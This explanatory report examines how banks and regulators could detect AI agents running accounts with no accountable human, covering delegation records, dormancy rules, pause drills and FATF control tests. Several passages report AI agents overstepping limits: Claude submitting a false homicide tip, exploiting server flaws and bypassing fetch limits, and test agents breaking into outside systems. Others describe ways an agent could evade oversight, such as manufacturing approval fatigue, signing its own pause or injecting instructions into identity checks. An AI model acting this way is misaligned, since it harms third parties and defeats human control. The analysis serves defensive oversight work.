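| Accounts with a principal that carry a record | Likelihood ratio of a missing record | Automated accounts without a record | Chance that such an account has no principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5,400,000 | about 1 in 54,000 |
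| 80% | 5 | 1,200,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 60,000 | about 1 in 600 |

Most of the benefit comes when adoption is already high. Raising adoption from nothing to 80 per cent multiplies the ratio by five, and raising it from 80 to 99 per cent multiplies it by another twenty. At five minutes an account, one analyst would need about 55 years to review the accounts without a record if adoption were 80 per cent, and less than three years if it were 99 per cent.

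Now suppose that a share *f* of the accounts without a principal obtain a record by one of the routes above. Only the rest lack one, so the ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

If half of them succeed, the ratio at 99 per cent adoption falls from 100 to 50, and a search for missing records can find at most 50 of the 100 accounts. A missing record is no evidence either way if *f* equals *r*, and is slightly reassuring if *f* is larger. *f* could be larger early on, when honest owners see little need for a record and an agent with something to hide wants to look legitimate. With *r* at 10 per cent and *f* at 30 per cent, the ratio is about 0.8.

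The quality of issuers also determines how much a record should reassure a bank. Having a record multiplies the odds that an account has no principal by *f* / *r*. At 99 per cent adoption, if only 1 per cent of the accounts without a principal can get a record, having one divides those odds by about 99. If half can get one, it only roughly halves them.

A bank would have to measure *r* separately for different kinds of customer. Large companies that buy agents from established platforms may adopt records quickly, while people who build their own agents at home may take years. A single average would make the home-built agents look far more suspicious than they are.

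The bank also has to know which accounts are operated by software, since an owner who types in her own payments needs no delegation record. The automation detector can pick out the accounts that ought to have a record. An AI that hires a student to make its payments by hand would avoid the check.

A record that fails a check needs different treatment from a missing one. Agarwal and colleagues note that tokens can fail because an issuer has replaced its signing key. An expired or unreadable record is probably a technical fault, and a working replacement should arrive soon. If a record is valid, the bank can call the person it names. If she says she has never heard of the agent, that is much stronger evidence than a failed check that she didn't authorise it.

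### Making agent identity compulsory

"Know your agent" rules would extend know-your-customer checks to the software that acts for a customer. Davidovic and Tourpe say in a note that regulators need to consider the implications of such rules, under which financial bots would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities, but they do not recommend a law. Denton, writing in a personal capacity, lists compulsory registration of agent-controlled wallets as one possible rule, alongside spending caps and powers to cut agents off. Denton imagines a two-tier financial system in which people keep their current freedom over their own money and agents face tighter limits.

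The best argument for making records compulsory is that a missing record means more when almost every owner has one. Voluntary adoption could stall at 80 per cent, where a missing record means little, while a legal deadline might push it close to 99 per cent. The UK's identity checks for company directors and owners suggest that deadlines can work fairly quickly. A deadline also gives honest owners who have put off getting a record a reason to get one, which makes it easier to contact the remaining owners individually.

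Making records compulsory would also make them more valuable to people who should not have them. Agarwal and colleagues already warn that long-lived tokens can be "captured, farmed, and resold". Suppose a law raised *r* from 80 to 99 per cent, and *f* rose from zero to 60 per cent as a market in rented identities grew. The ratio for a missing record would still improve from 5 to 40. But 60 of the 100 accounts would now have valid records, and a bank that searched only for missing ones would overlook them. A compulsory scheme therefore needs strict rules for issuers at least as much as penalties for owners.

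To help an investigator, a register would also have to lead to a natural person who authorised the agent and can stop it. A link to a legal entity may lead only to a company with no accountable person behind it, and a list of wallets might not identify any owner. Registration can establish very little, as in the voluntary ERC-8004 registry, where most entries on Base had no working service behind them.

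Privacy is a serious objection. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the identity details in a KYAPay token, such as the person's email address, stay the same from one visit to the next. A seller could connect what her agent looked at on Monday with what she bought in a physical shop on Friday. If every agent had to carry such a token, people might be unable to browse anonymously through an agent, even when buying nothing.

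AP2 and Verifiable Intent both partly address this problem through selective disclosure, which reveals to each party only the details it needs. In one AP2 sample, the owner's credential discloses the last four digits of her card, the card network and a reference number, but not her name. An image library doesn't need to know who she is, provided that an investigator with legal authority can find out from the card issuer. This arrangement protects her from the library but not from a careless or intrusive issuer, which would hold a detailed record of her agents' activity.

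Compulsory records would also give the companies that issue them power over who may use an agent. Visa vets agents before approving them, according to VentureBeat, and a hobbyist's shopping agent may struggle to pass. KYAPay permits many issuers, but large websites could choose to trust only a few. The draft also lets sites report bad behaviour to an issuer, which may then refuse further tokens to a person or a whole platform. It says issuers should corroborate such reports, but doesn't specify what evidence they need or how to guard against false accusations.

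Excluding honest people would be unfair to them and would also weaken the monitoring. If issuers turn away 5 per cent of honest owners, and those owners keep using agents, *r* cannot exceed 95 per cent and the ratio for a missing record cannot exceed 20. A low-cost public issuer and a right of appeal would therefore help the bank too.

Accounts on payment systems open to anyone are the hardest to cover. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts regulated finance, where an agent must pass account opening and identity checks, with public blockchains, where software can use a wallet without these checks. Denton expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to remain points of control, which is probably right for an agent that needs to pay an ordinary landlord or printer. But an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on a service like Conway Cloud, which accepted them without an identity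 check, might never need an exchange. Compulsory registration would reach such an agent only if the rule also covered the businesses that rent servers to it.

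## Checking that a human can still intervene

If the poster shop's owner passed every identity check, signed a delegation record for her agent and died a week later, the agent would keep buying paper. To check whether anyone is still in charge, a bank can wait to see whether a person intervenes, or it can ask the owner to do something only she should be able to do. Waiting takes little effort, but many honest owners leave their accounts alone for years. Asking is quicker, and the bank usually learns more from it, provided that software can't answer in her place.

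### What counts as an intervention

A person intervenes when they change what an account or its agent is allowed to do, or when they respond to something the software was not set up to handle. That person can be the owner or someone the owner has put in charge, such as a bookkeeper.

| Event | Intervention? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner lowers the agent's spending limit | Yes | She changed what the agent may do |
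| She answers the bank's question about a payment | Yes | Nobody could have scheduled the answer |
| She disputes a charge | Yes | She noticed a payment and objected to it |
| She replaces a lost key | Yes | She decided who can use the account |
| The monthly rent goes out | No | She made that decision when she set up the payment |
| A budgeting app logs in overnight | No | No person took part |
| She taps "approve" on the agent's request | Sometimes | She may not have read it |

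A bank sees only records of these events, and software can produce most of the same records. An agent that has the owner's password could raise its own limit, and one that reads her email could answer the bank's question. So it matters how an act reached the bank. A limit change that the owner makes at a branch counter is much stronger evidence of a person than one that arrives over the connection the agent uses for payments. Stephen T argues that any change to an agent's limits should be as easy to detect and trace as a breach of them, because a limit that can be changed without anyone noticing does not restrain the agent.

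The bank needs to keep two dates for each account, one for the last activity of any kind and one for the last human intervention. If an agent runs the account, the first date will nearly always be today.

### How American law measures silence

American states have had unclaimed-property laws for decades. When a bank has not heard from a depositor for long enough, it must hand the money to the state, where the owner can still claim it. Every state has such a law, according to *The Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act (2016)*, the Uniform Law Commission's summary of the model act it wrote for states to adopt.

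The Maine Legislature hosts a copy of the act with its drafters' comments. The waiting period for most bank deposits is three years, and any "indication of interest" by the owner restarts it. The 1981 version of the act cut the general period from seven years to five, and the 1995 version cut it to three. A few kinds of property have their own periods, such as fifteen years for traveller's cheques and one year for unpaid wages.

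States differ over when the three years begin. In Arizona, they begin when the deposit matures or when the owner last showed interest, whichever comes first, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. *Review of Arkansas statute regarding presumptions of abandonment* (Wood, 2025) describes much the same rule in Arkansas. A current account has no maturity date, so for most purposes the period presumably starts at the owner's last contact.

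Under the model act, writing to the bank, checking a balance or cashing a dividend cheque counts as contact from the owner. A phone call counts only if the bank makes a record of it at the time. Anything else counts if it reasonably shows that the owner knows the property exists.

Automatic transactions mostly count too. The act includes "an automatic deposit or withdrawal previously authorized by the apparent owner", but excludes automatically reinvested dividends and interest. This fits the law's purpose of not treating money as abandoned when its owner knows about it. Someone whose salary arrives in an account every month probably hasn't forgotten the account.

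The same rule would prevent a search from finding missing principals. If the poster shop's owner died, her agent's daily payments could each restart the dormancy period, and the account might never become dormant. The act also presumes that an owner's agent acts on the owner's behalf, although one could argue that she never authorised those particular payments. Its drafters presumably had lawyers and bookkeepers in mind in 2016, but a bank might read "agent" to include software.

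Delaware's list of what shows an owner's interest, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, includes "activity directed by an owner" but has no separate item for automatic deposits and withdrawals. It also excludes automatic loans that pay an insurance policy's premiums. This list is closer to what a monitor needs, although a standing order is arguably still directed by the owner.

The model act's rule for shares is more useful because it separates shareholders who are merely quiet from those nobody can reach. The three years begin only when a second letter in a row comes back undelivered. A company that doesn't write to its shareholders by post must email them within two years of their last contact, and must send a letter if the email bounces or goes unanswered for 30 days. A shareholder who throws every letter away therefore keeps her shares indefinitely, because the letters don't come back.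 The rule is imperfect, since a letter to a dead shareholder's flat may well not come back either.

For life insurance, the act also covers comparing customers' names with federal death records. The insurer has to validate any match. A bank could run the same comparison on agent-operated accounts whose owners have been silent, and a confirmed death would be far more informative than another year of waiting. The comparison would miss invented owners because they have no death records.

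The act treats cryptocurrency as property, but its duties fall on a "holder", meaning someone obliged to keep the property for its owner, such as an exchange. A wallet whose key belongs to the agent has no holder, so no company has to write to anyone.

### What a year of silence is worth

Suppose the owners of automated accounts intervene at random times, three times a year on average. The chance that an owner does not intervene for *t* years is then e^(−3*t*), or about 5 per cent for one year. If accounts with no accountable human never show an intervention, a year without intervention has a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.05, or 20, in favour of there being no such human.

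But some people rarely touch an account that works. Suppose that 10 per cent are passive owners, who intervene on average once every five years. The share of accounts with a principal that are silent for *t* years becomes:

silent share = 0.9e^(−3*t*) + 0.1e^(−0.2*t*)

| Time without an intervention (assumed rates) | Silent share, no passive owners | Likelihood ratio | Silent share, 10% passive owners | Likelihood ratio |
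|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0% | 20 | 12.7% | 8 |
| 2 years | 0.25% | about 400 | 6.9% | 14 |
| 3 years | 0.012% | about 8,100 | 5.5% | 18 |

A second year of waiting would make silence twenty times as informative if there were no passive owners, but with them the ratio less than doubles. By then about 97 per cent of the silent owners are passive, and only about 18 per cent of those leave the silent group each year. The ratio would take more than 18 years to reach 400.

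At the bank in the earlier examples, software operates 6,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them have no principal. About 760,000 accounts with a principal would be silent for a year, so a silent account would have about a 1 in 7,600 chance of having no principal. After two years, about 416,000 would still be silent and the chance would be about 1 in 4,200, but an agent with money could do a lot in the extra year.

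These figures also overstate how well the method works, because they assume that all 100 accounts stay silent. The student who forwards money for a stranger logs in every day and answers her phone, and an agent that knows the rule could change a trivial setting twice a year. If half of the 100 produce something that the bank records as an intervention, the ratio for a silent year falls from 8 to about 4. An agent that moves to a new account every few months would never meet the condition, because none of its accounts would be old enough to have been silent for a year.

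A bank can learn more from waiting for an owner to intervene if it measures how common passive owners are in each group of customers. People who run a business through an account probably intervene more often than people who set up a savings plan and forgot it. In groups where owners rarely intervene, the bank has to ask the owner to respond.

### Challenges that only a person should be able to meet

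A challenge is a request that an accountable owner could meet but an account without such an owner should fail. The costs and delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Challenge | Cost to the bank | Delay | What success shows | Who might pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the number on file | Minutes of staff time | Minutes to days | Someone at that number knows about the account | A front, or software with a cloned voice |
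| Fresh online identity check | Low once automated | Often the same day | The named person is probably alive and taking part | A front, or a good deepfake |
| Visit in person | An hour or more of staff time | Days or weeks | A living person matches the documents | A front |
| Signed instruction to pause the agent | Almost nothing | Minutes | Whoever holds the key can stop the agent | A thief, or an agent that holds the key itself |

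For a call-back, the bank dials the number it already has, since a number that comes with a suspicious request may belong to whoever sent the request. Correct answers about the dates and amounts of recent payments are weak evidence that a human is on the line, because an agent with access to the whole ledger could answer better than most owners. A shop's owner might need a minute to remember why she paid a designer in March. Asking why she chose that designer is a better question, though a language model could invent an answer to that as well.

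A fresh identity check can be quick. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that carry out identity checks for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases that used to take several days of manual work now finish the same day. The checks were on new customers, but a repeat check would involve many of the same steps.

Two problems from that deployment would matter more if a bank challenged millions of people. First, the system read an out-of-date policy and kept requiring extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Second, Guda and colleagues warn that a document can contain text which the AI model checking it treats as an instruction. They reduce this risk by passing the model only the fields it needs, but a crafted entry in one of those fields could still get through, so an agent might pass an automated check without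 having to fool the camera.

Camera checks are not reliable either, since criminals have already got past facial recognition. Requiring a visit to a branch avoids deepfakes, but it is slow and shuts out customers who live abroad or can't easily travel. It also doesn't stop someone hired as a front, who can bring her own passport.

The pause instruction is the only one of the four that tests whether anyone can stop the agent. It could work like this:

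1. The bank contacts the owner at a time the agent can't predict, through a channel the agent doesn't use.
2. She signs an instruction to pause the agent for an hour.
3. The bank checks that payments stop on every card and account it can see.
4. She starts the agent again.

The third step matters because agents can hold several credentials and start other agents. Stephen T proposes a similar drill for banks' own agents, in which the bank shuts the agent down within a time limit and cancels all its credentials, open sessions and sub-agents. He cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, in which about 34 per cent named kill-switch procedures as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for. If banks find this hard, a poster shop may too. A failed pause could just mean that the owner never learned where the button is, but she needs to know that, so the test would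 still have been useful.

A successful pause doesn't by itself show that a human is there. The masterless poster seller holds its own key and could sign the pause instruction, do nothing for an hour and start again. An identity check shows that a person exists, but not that she controls anything. The bank learns most by doing both checks in one sitting, with the woman whose face matches the passport pressing the button while a clerk watches the payments stop. A front could still pass if the stranger behind her was listening and paused the agent on cue, but the two would have to coordinate at a time he did not choose.

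Guda and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system and have real authority to halt it. They conclude that an agent which no human has the power to stop fails that article even if nobody attacks or misuses it. The article applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, which a shop's purchasing agent probably isn't.

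### How many owners would answer

Few good figures exist on how many honest owners respond to a challenge. In the UK's identity checks for company owners, many people seem to have complied only as the deadline approached. A bank's letter carries less authority than a legal duty, but a bank can stop a payment, which tends to get an owner's attention sooner than a deadline months away.

Some honest people will also refuse on principle, because banks have spent years telling customers to distrust unexpected calls that ask them to prove who they are. A sensible customer will hang up and ring the number printed on her card, so the bank should treat the call back as a success and allow time for it.

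How much a failure tells depends on how hard the bank has tried. Suppose that 40 per cent of accountable owners respond to a first message, and that 98 per cent do so after a month of calls, letters and a warning that payments will stop. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 accounts without a principal manage to pass at either stage. The likelihood ratios for a failure are then:

- after the first message, 0.90/0.60 = 1.5
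- after the month, 0.90/0.02 = 45

A month of persistent requests would then give the bank about three times as much evidence as two years of silence. If the bank challenged all 6,000,000 automated accounts, about 120,000 with a principal would still fail, along with 90 without one, so a failed account would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of having no principal. Failing is therefore grounds for a closer look, but weak grounds for seizing anyone's money. Passing divides the odds that an account has no principal by about ten, or by less if fronts and deepfakes pass more often than assumed here.

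Passive owners would fail this check more often than other owners, since someone who ignores an account for years may also ignore letters about it. An investigator who combines the two signs has to allow for that overlap.

### Having the power to stop an agent and knowing what it does

An owner can pass all of these challenges without knowing what her agent did yesterday. A case from the summer of 2026 involved no money but shows how long an owner can go without knowing. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site that collects tips for the Philadelphia police, and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved killing.

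CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the false tip. Until then, the police had not known about it. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months.

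Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notification, describes four kinds of behaviour the company had not intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found minimal and much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

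Throughout those 81 days, a responsible company existed and its staff could have ended the exercise at any time. The company could also be reached, since police officials met Anthropic's representatives after the disclosure, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). It would have passed the three-part test on any day of the summer. But it was not paying attention to this run, much as OpenAI's staff were not paying attention when their test agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

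Monitoring takes a lot of work even for a company that keeps complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did. The search missed a batch of transcripts, so the company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator.

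Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 83 working years to finish them. Whoever oversees a busy agent will have to rely on software to choose what a human should review, but in this case the first search missed something for weeks.

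A bank that runs a pause test therefore still has to ask the owner about particular payments. If the poster shop's owner can stop her agent within minutes but is surprised to hear about $900 of rented servers, the useful response is to send her the list of payments, because she is better placed than the bank to decide what happens next.

### Approval fatigue

Making the agent ask before every payment does not guarantee the owner's attention. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 small payments a day and the owner spends 20 seconds on each request. That takes her more than an hour a day, and almost all the requests are for routine purchases such as ink. Within a week or two she will probably be tapping "approve" without reading. The bank's log would still show 6,000 human decisions a month, so the account would look very well supervised.

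This habit is called approval fatigue, and someone can create it on purpose. Stephen T describes attackers who send large numbers of harmless-looking requests until the reviewer approves by reflex, then slip in the one they care about. A misaligned agent could do the same to its owner by asking for approval of everything, and to the owner it would look very conscientious.

Refusals are better evidence that an owner is paying attention than approvals are. So is how long she keeps a request open, since nobody reads an invoice in half a second. But if her agent only proposes sensible purchases, she may have nothing to refuse. The company that provides the agent could test her by occasionally inserting an absurd request, such as $400 of garden furniture for a poster shop, and cancelling it if she approves. Employers already test staff this way with fake phishing emails. One careless approval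 would mean little, but an owner who approves these requests every time is not supervising the agent, and the bank should stop counting her approvals as interventions.

It would be better to ask the owner for approval less often. Stephen T accepts that people can't review every action of a fast agent, and recommends hard limits on spending and payees, enforced by ordinary software outside the AI model. People set the limits, review the exceptions and check a sample of the rest. If the owner allows $50 a day at her usual suppliers and the agent asks her only about payments outside those limits, she might get three requests a month. With so few, she would have some reason to read them, and a bank would be more likely to believe that she had.

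## Checking who holds control and who receives the money

A bank can ask an owner to pause an agent only if it knows whom to call. Sometimes the named owner is invented, or the account is a cryptocurrency wallet that never had a name attached. An investigator then has to trace the activity to a person by asking who can change or stop it and who gains from it.

Financial regulators face the same problem with decentralised finance (DeFi), which includes lending and currency exchange services that run on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. For example, a borrower deposits collateral and the program releases the loan without a bank employee taking part. Many of these services claim that nobody runs them, which would leave regulators with nobody to regulate. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)*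 (July 2026) explains how to test that claim.

### Three kinds of service

FATF sorts DeFi services by who controls them:

| Who controls the service | Do FATF's standards apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the authorities can identify | Yes | The controllers need a licence or registration, and banks carry out due diligence on the service |
| People who exist but whom nobody can identify | Yes, but authorities struggle to enforce them | Authorities search for the controllers; if they fail, they treat the service as if it had none, but keep looking |
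| Nobody | No | Authorities rely on the businesses around the service, and banks check the service's users themselves |

Businesses around a service can still restrict the movement of money. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, and according to FATF, stablecoins make up 90 per cent of the cryptoassets in DeFi. Exchanges can block money on its way to a bank account, but FATF expects exchanges to matter less as people spend cryptocurrency directly.

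An account has no accountable human if nobody controls it, or if its controller is hidden and so can't be questioned. A bank might reasonably take the same precautions in both cases, but anyone watching for an AI acting alone needs to distinguish them, since a hidden controller is probably an ordinary criminal or a developer who likes privacy. Failing to find a controller doesn't prove that none exists. FATF suggests that supervisors record what they tried and reassess it from time to time, and a bank could do the same.

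Few countries have made much progress with this. Of the 142 that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that FATF's standards cover, and only two had licensed or registered one. Some of the 132 may have no such services. Still, the method has a short track record, and for now it is mainly useful as a list of good questions.

### Signs that somebody is in control

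FATF understands control as the ability to take key decisions. A person who draws a significant economic benefit from a service can also count as a controller, though someone who merely owns a token that rises in price does not. The report lists twelve signs of control, of which six are the most useful for judging an account:

- Someone can upgrade or halt the service. A person with an upgrade key can replace the program with a different one. A secret back door is more suspicious than a published emergency brake, which may exist only to stop a theft.
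- Someone can set its parameters, such as the fees or the amount of collateral that borrowers must deposit.
- Part of the fees goes to particular blockchain addresses.
- A few people hold most of the votes. Many services let the owners of a special token vote on changes, with one vote per token.
- Someone runs the website or app through which most customers reach the program, and so decides what they can see and do.
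- Certain people have signing authority. For example, moving the service's funds may require signatures from three of five people.

FATF sets no score or threshold, and tells supervisors to apply the signs flexibly. Tracing the money can expose a false claim that the other signs would not reveal. The founders of Forsage, an investment scheme, claimed that all its income went to users, but part of the program sent money to wallets they controlled. American prosecutors have charged the founders with fraud.

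### When a service claims that nobody is in charge

FATF finds that central control "frequently" persists in services that call themselves decentralised. One of its examples is Ooki DAO, a trading service. A company called bZeroX ran the software before handing it to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token owners vote on decisions. The founders advertised the change as a way to avoid American financial regulation. But they kept tokens that let them propose and vote on changes, and in practice they remained in control. In June 2023 a federal judge ordered the DAO to pay more than $643,000. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

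Voting power in DeFi services often seems to be concentrated. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, studied four services in 2022 and 2023. At Uniswap, which lets people trade cryptocurrencies, 324,704 addresses held voting tokens in October 2022, but the top 100 held 85 per cent of the tokens. The top 100 held more than 80 per cent at the other three services too.

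The number of addresses holding a token may not match the number of owners. A cryptocurrency exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. One owner can also spread tokens over many addresses, which makes ownership look less concentrated. Born and colleagues had to add up the holdings at nine addresses to estimate the total for a single exchange, Binance.

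Finding the voters' names was harder still. The most active voters were mostly delegates, who vote with tokens that belong to others. Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and code repositories but could not identify between a third and almost half of the top voters. An investigator should therefore expect to find evidence that a controller exists well before learning who it is.

The evidence is a good reason to look for a controller when someone advertises an agent as independent. Conway's Automaton, for instance, supposedly needed no human operator, but its developer was paying for server credits with his own credit cards. The evidence doesn't show how often claims of having no controller are false, because FATF gives no count and the four services are too few and too large to represent the rest.

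Ownership in registers of AI agents is also concentrated. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) traces the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry to 394 owner wallets, and the top ten wallets held 51.4 per cent of the agents. However, an account that receives many registrations may only handle registration and not run the agents. Xiong and colleagues found an account on the Base blockchain, associated with a platform called Nookplot, that received 6,975 registrations and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. An investigator therefore has to find out who can direct each agent now.

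### Asking the same questions about one account

FATF wrote its signs for services with many users, not for a single account that an AI agent runs. This table's adaptation of them is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it.

| Sign in DeFi | Question about an agent's account | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signing authority | Who holds the keys or passwords? | Someone may have a copy that nobody knows about |
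| Power to upgrade or halt | Who can switch the agent off? | The hosting company can, but it may know nothing about the agent |
| Setting parameters | Who sets its goals and spending limits? | The agent may be able to change them itself |
| Running the website | Who pays for the servers and has the hosting login? | The name on the bill may belong to a front |
| Fee flows | Where does surplus money end up? | There may be no surplus yet |
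| Concentrated votes | If several people share control, how many must agree? | One person may hold several of the keys |

The question about keys is the most direct, but it can only prove that a person holds the key, not that nobody does. If the shop owner signs a fresh message with the wallet's key, she has shown that she holds it. If nobody comes forward, the key may belong to the agent alone, or to a developer who prefers to stay silent. A valid signature on a blockchain doesn't show how many copies of the key exist.

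The investigator also has to ask about the right wallet. Jin and colleagues point out that one party may own an agent's registration while a separate wallet carries out its transactions, so a person who proves that she owns the registration might have no access to the money. The 746 registered agents they sampled led to only 605 distinct wallets, so some agents share one.

Server bills can lead to a person quickly. If a human's credit card pays for the hosting, the card's issuer has a name on file, and that person can probably stop the agent by cancelling the card. If the agent pays from its own wallet, the bill won't lead to anyone, but someone may still have the hosting login and be able to shut the agent down with it.

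The person to look for has some control over the agent itself, not just over the machines it runs on. A hosting company can nearly always shut down an agent on its machines, but that doesn't make the company the agent's principal, because it did not choose what the agent buys and could not explain the agent's payments to an investigator. FATF makes a similar distinction when it says that its standards generally do not apply to the blockchain on which a DeFi service runs.

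Different people may control an agent and receive its money. A developer might write the agent's instructions, an employee might hold the key, and an investor might take the profits. FATF says that having several controllers does not reduce their obligations. An account has an accountable human if at least one person passes the three-part test. The investor would not pass just by taking the profits, because someone can receive money from an agent without being able to stop it.

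FATF also wants every DeFi service to name a contact for the authorities. If a service has no controller, the contact could be one of the developers who created it. A bank could also ask for a contact for each agent's account, but it should not assume that the contact controls the agent. A developer who responds to questions about the code is helpful, but if she can no longer change or stop the agent, the account still has no accountable human.

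### Does it matter if the money never reaches a person?

An agent that works for nobody has no obvious person to give its surplus to. Because it doesn't need a home or a pension, it might spend everything on computing and further agents. This suggests a simple test of tracing an account's money and treating the account as dangerous if none of the money ever reaches a person.

To test this method, suppose an agent with no owner sells an online tool that turns spreadsheets into charts, and a young firm sells a similar tool. The firm's two founders live on their savings and put every dollar it earns back into the business.

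| One month | Agent with no owner | Firm with two founders |
|---|---|---|
| **Income from customers** | **$12,000** | **$12,000** |
| AI models | $4,800 | $3,600 |
| Cloud servers | $3,900 | $3,700 |
| Services from other AI agents | $1,100 | $700 |
| Advertising | $600 | $1,800 |
| Freelance designers | $500 | $900 |
| Web address and payment fees | $500 | $500 |
| Money for new agents' wallets | $600 | $0 |
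| Tax, insurance and an accountant | $0 | $650 |
| Founders' travel and phone bills | $0 | $150 |
| Salaries and dividends | $0 | $0 |
| **Left at the end of the month** | **$0** | **$0** |

The most obvious lines do not distinguish the agent from the firm. Both businesses have the same income, neither pays a salary or dividend, and neither has money left over. The agent spends about 87 per cent of its money on computing and other agents and the firm about 67 per cent, but a firm training its own AI model could easily spend a larger share than the agent does.

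Both businesses also pay freelance designers, so the test has to exclude payments for work and count only money that someone receives because the business is theirs. By that test, both businesses look equally dangerous.

Three of the smaller spending lines do differ. The firm spends money on tax, insurance and an accountant, which suggests somebody expects to be held responsible for it. It also pays for train tickets and phones, which software has little use for. The agent sends $600 to wallets for new agents. None of these differences is conclusive, because a new firm may owe no tax yet, its founders may pay for their own train tickets, and a company might give each of its agents a separate wallet. An agent that knew what investigators look for could also hire an accountant.

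The most important difference, which the table doesn't show, is that the founders could pay themselves $2,000 tomorrow or sell the firm, while nobody has that power over the agent's money. It is therefore better to ask who could take the surplus than who has taken it so far, and a bank can ask the customer directly. The bank can also look at a longer period, since founders usually put in money at the start and eventually want a salary. A person might also have made the agent's first deposit, but that person can't get it back.

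An investigator can also check where the money would go if the agent shut down. In the EternalSeedBox experiment, the fleet's ordinary payments went to hosting, but any leftover Bitcoin would go to the operator's wallet as a last resort, which connected the fleet to a person. An investigator would have to read the agent's code or instructions to find such a rule, because it leaves no trace until the agent shuts down.

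Suppose the bank from the earlier example, with 6,000,000 automated accounts, 100 of them without a principal, uses the simple test. If 80 of the 100 send no surplus to any person for a year, and 4 per cent of the accounts with a principal do the same, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.04, or 20. About 240,000 accounts would fit the pattern, and one in 3,000 of them would have no principal. An analyst who spent five minutes on each account would need about 11 years to review them all.

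The 4 per cent figure could easily be too low. Many companies might give an agent its own account just to buy computing, while paying out profits from another. If 20 per cent of accounts with a principal fitted the pattern, the ratio would fall to 4. The bank could reduce this problem by looking at all of a customer's accounts together.

The test also misses some dangerous accounts. A developer might release an agent, take a share of its profits and stay hidden, so that the money reaches a person nobody can find. An AI with the goal of influencing people might spend heavily on human helpers. The test would also miss a rogue agent whose owner still receives the profits. Conversely, an agent that spends everything on computing may only be selling charts. When no person receives the surplus, the investigator has a reason to look for whoever holds control, but little indication of how dangerous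 the agent is.

### What each institution can see

No single institution has all the evidence for these questions:

| Institution | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The customer's name and documents, and payments in and out of its own accounts | What the customer's servers do, and what happens at other banks |
| Card network | The card number, the merchant, the date and the total, for cards from many banks | The cardholder's name |
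| Cloud provider | The login, the payment method and how much computing the customer uses | Where the money came from |
| Blockchain analyst | Transfers between wallets, with their amounts and times | Who holds the keys |

The card network's row is based on Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice*, which says the company generally doesn't need a cardholder's name to process a payment. The network could notice that forty cards from a dozen banks all pay the same small hosting company, but it would have to ask the banks who holds the cards. It also sees only the total of each payment, so it can't tell whether $3,900 of cloud servers are used to display charts or run copies of an agent.

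Blockchain analysts can trace payments on a large scale. Jin and colleagues identified millions of agents' payments by starting from 105 addresses belonging to 21 companies that process them, then matching each transfer's payer, recipient and amount. But the work that agents do for that money mostly happens off the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues could not observe it, so they relied on what the agents' own descriptions advertised. FATF adds that analysts lose track of individual users when a smart contract pools many people's deposits, or when money moves to a newer blockchain that their tools don't cover.

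What a cloud provider can see depends on the service and the contract, so that row of the table is partly a guess. Servers can hold evidence that nobody else has. FATF describes Samourai, a service that mixed people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Authorities in Iceland obtained transaction data from Samourai's server in that country, and the data proved critical to the American investigation. The Americans needed a formal legal request to get the data, and they already knew which service they were investigating.

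The $600 that the chart-selling agent spends on new agents shows how the evidence gets divided. Suppose the agent has a bank account in an invented name and sends the money through a cryptocurrency exchange:

1. The bank sees a customer send $600 to an exchange, as many customers do.
2. The exchange sees the same customer buy stablecoins and move them to an outside wallet.
3. A blockchain analyst sees the new wallet pay a hosting company, but has no name for either wallet.
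4. The hosting company sees a new customer rent a server and install some software.

Each of the four steps is ordinary on its own, so only someone who could connect them all would see that an agent with an invented owner is paying for a copy of itself.

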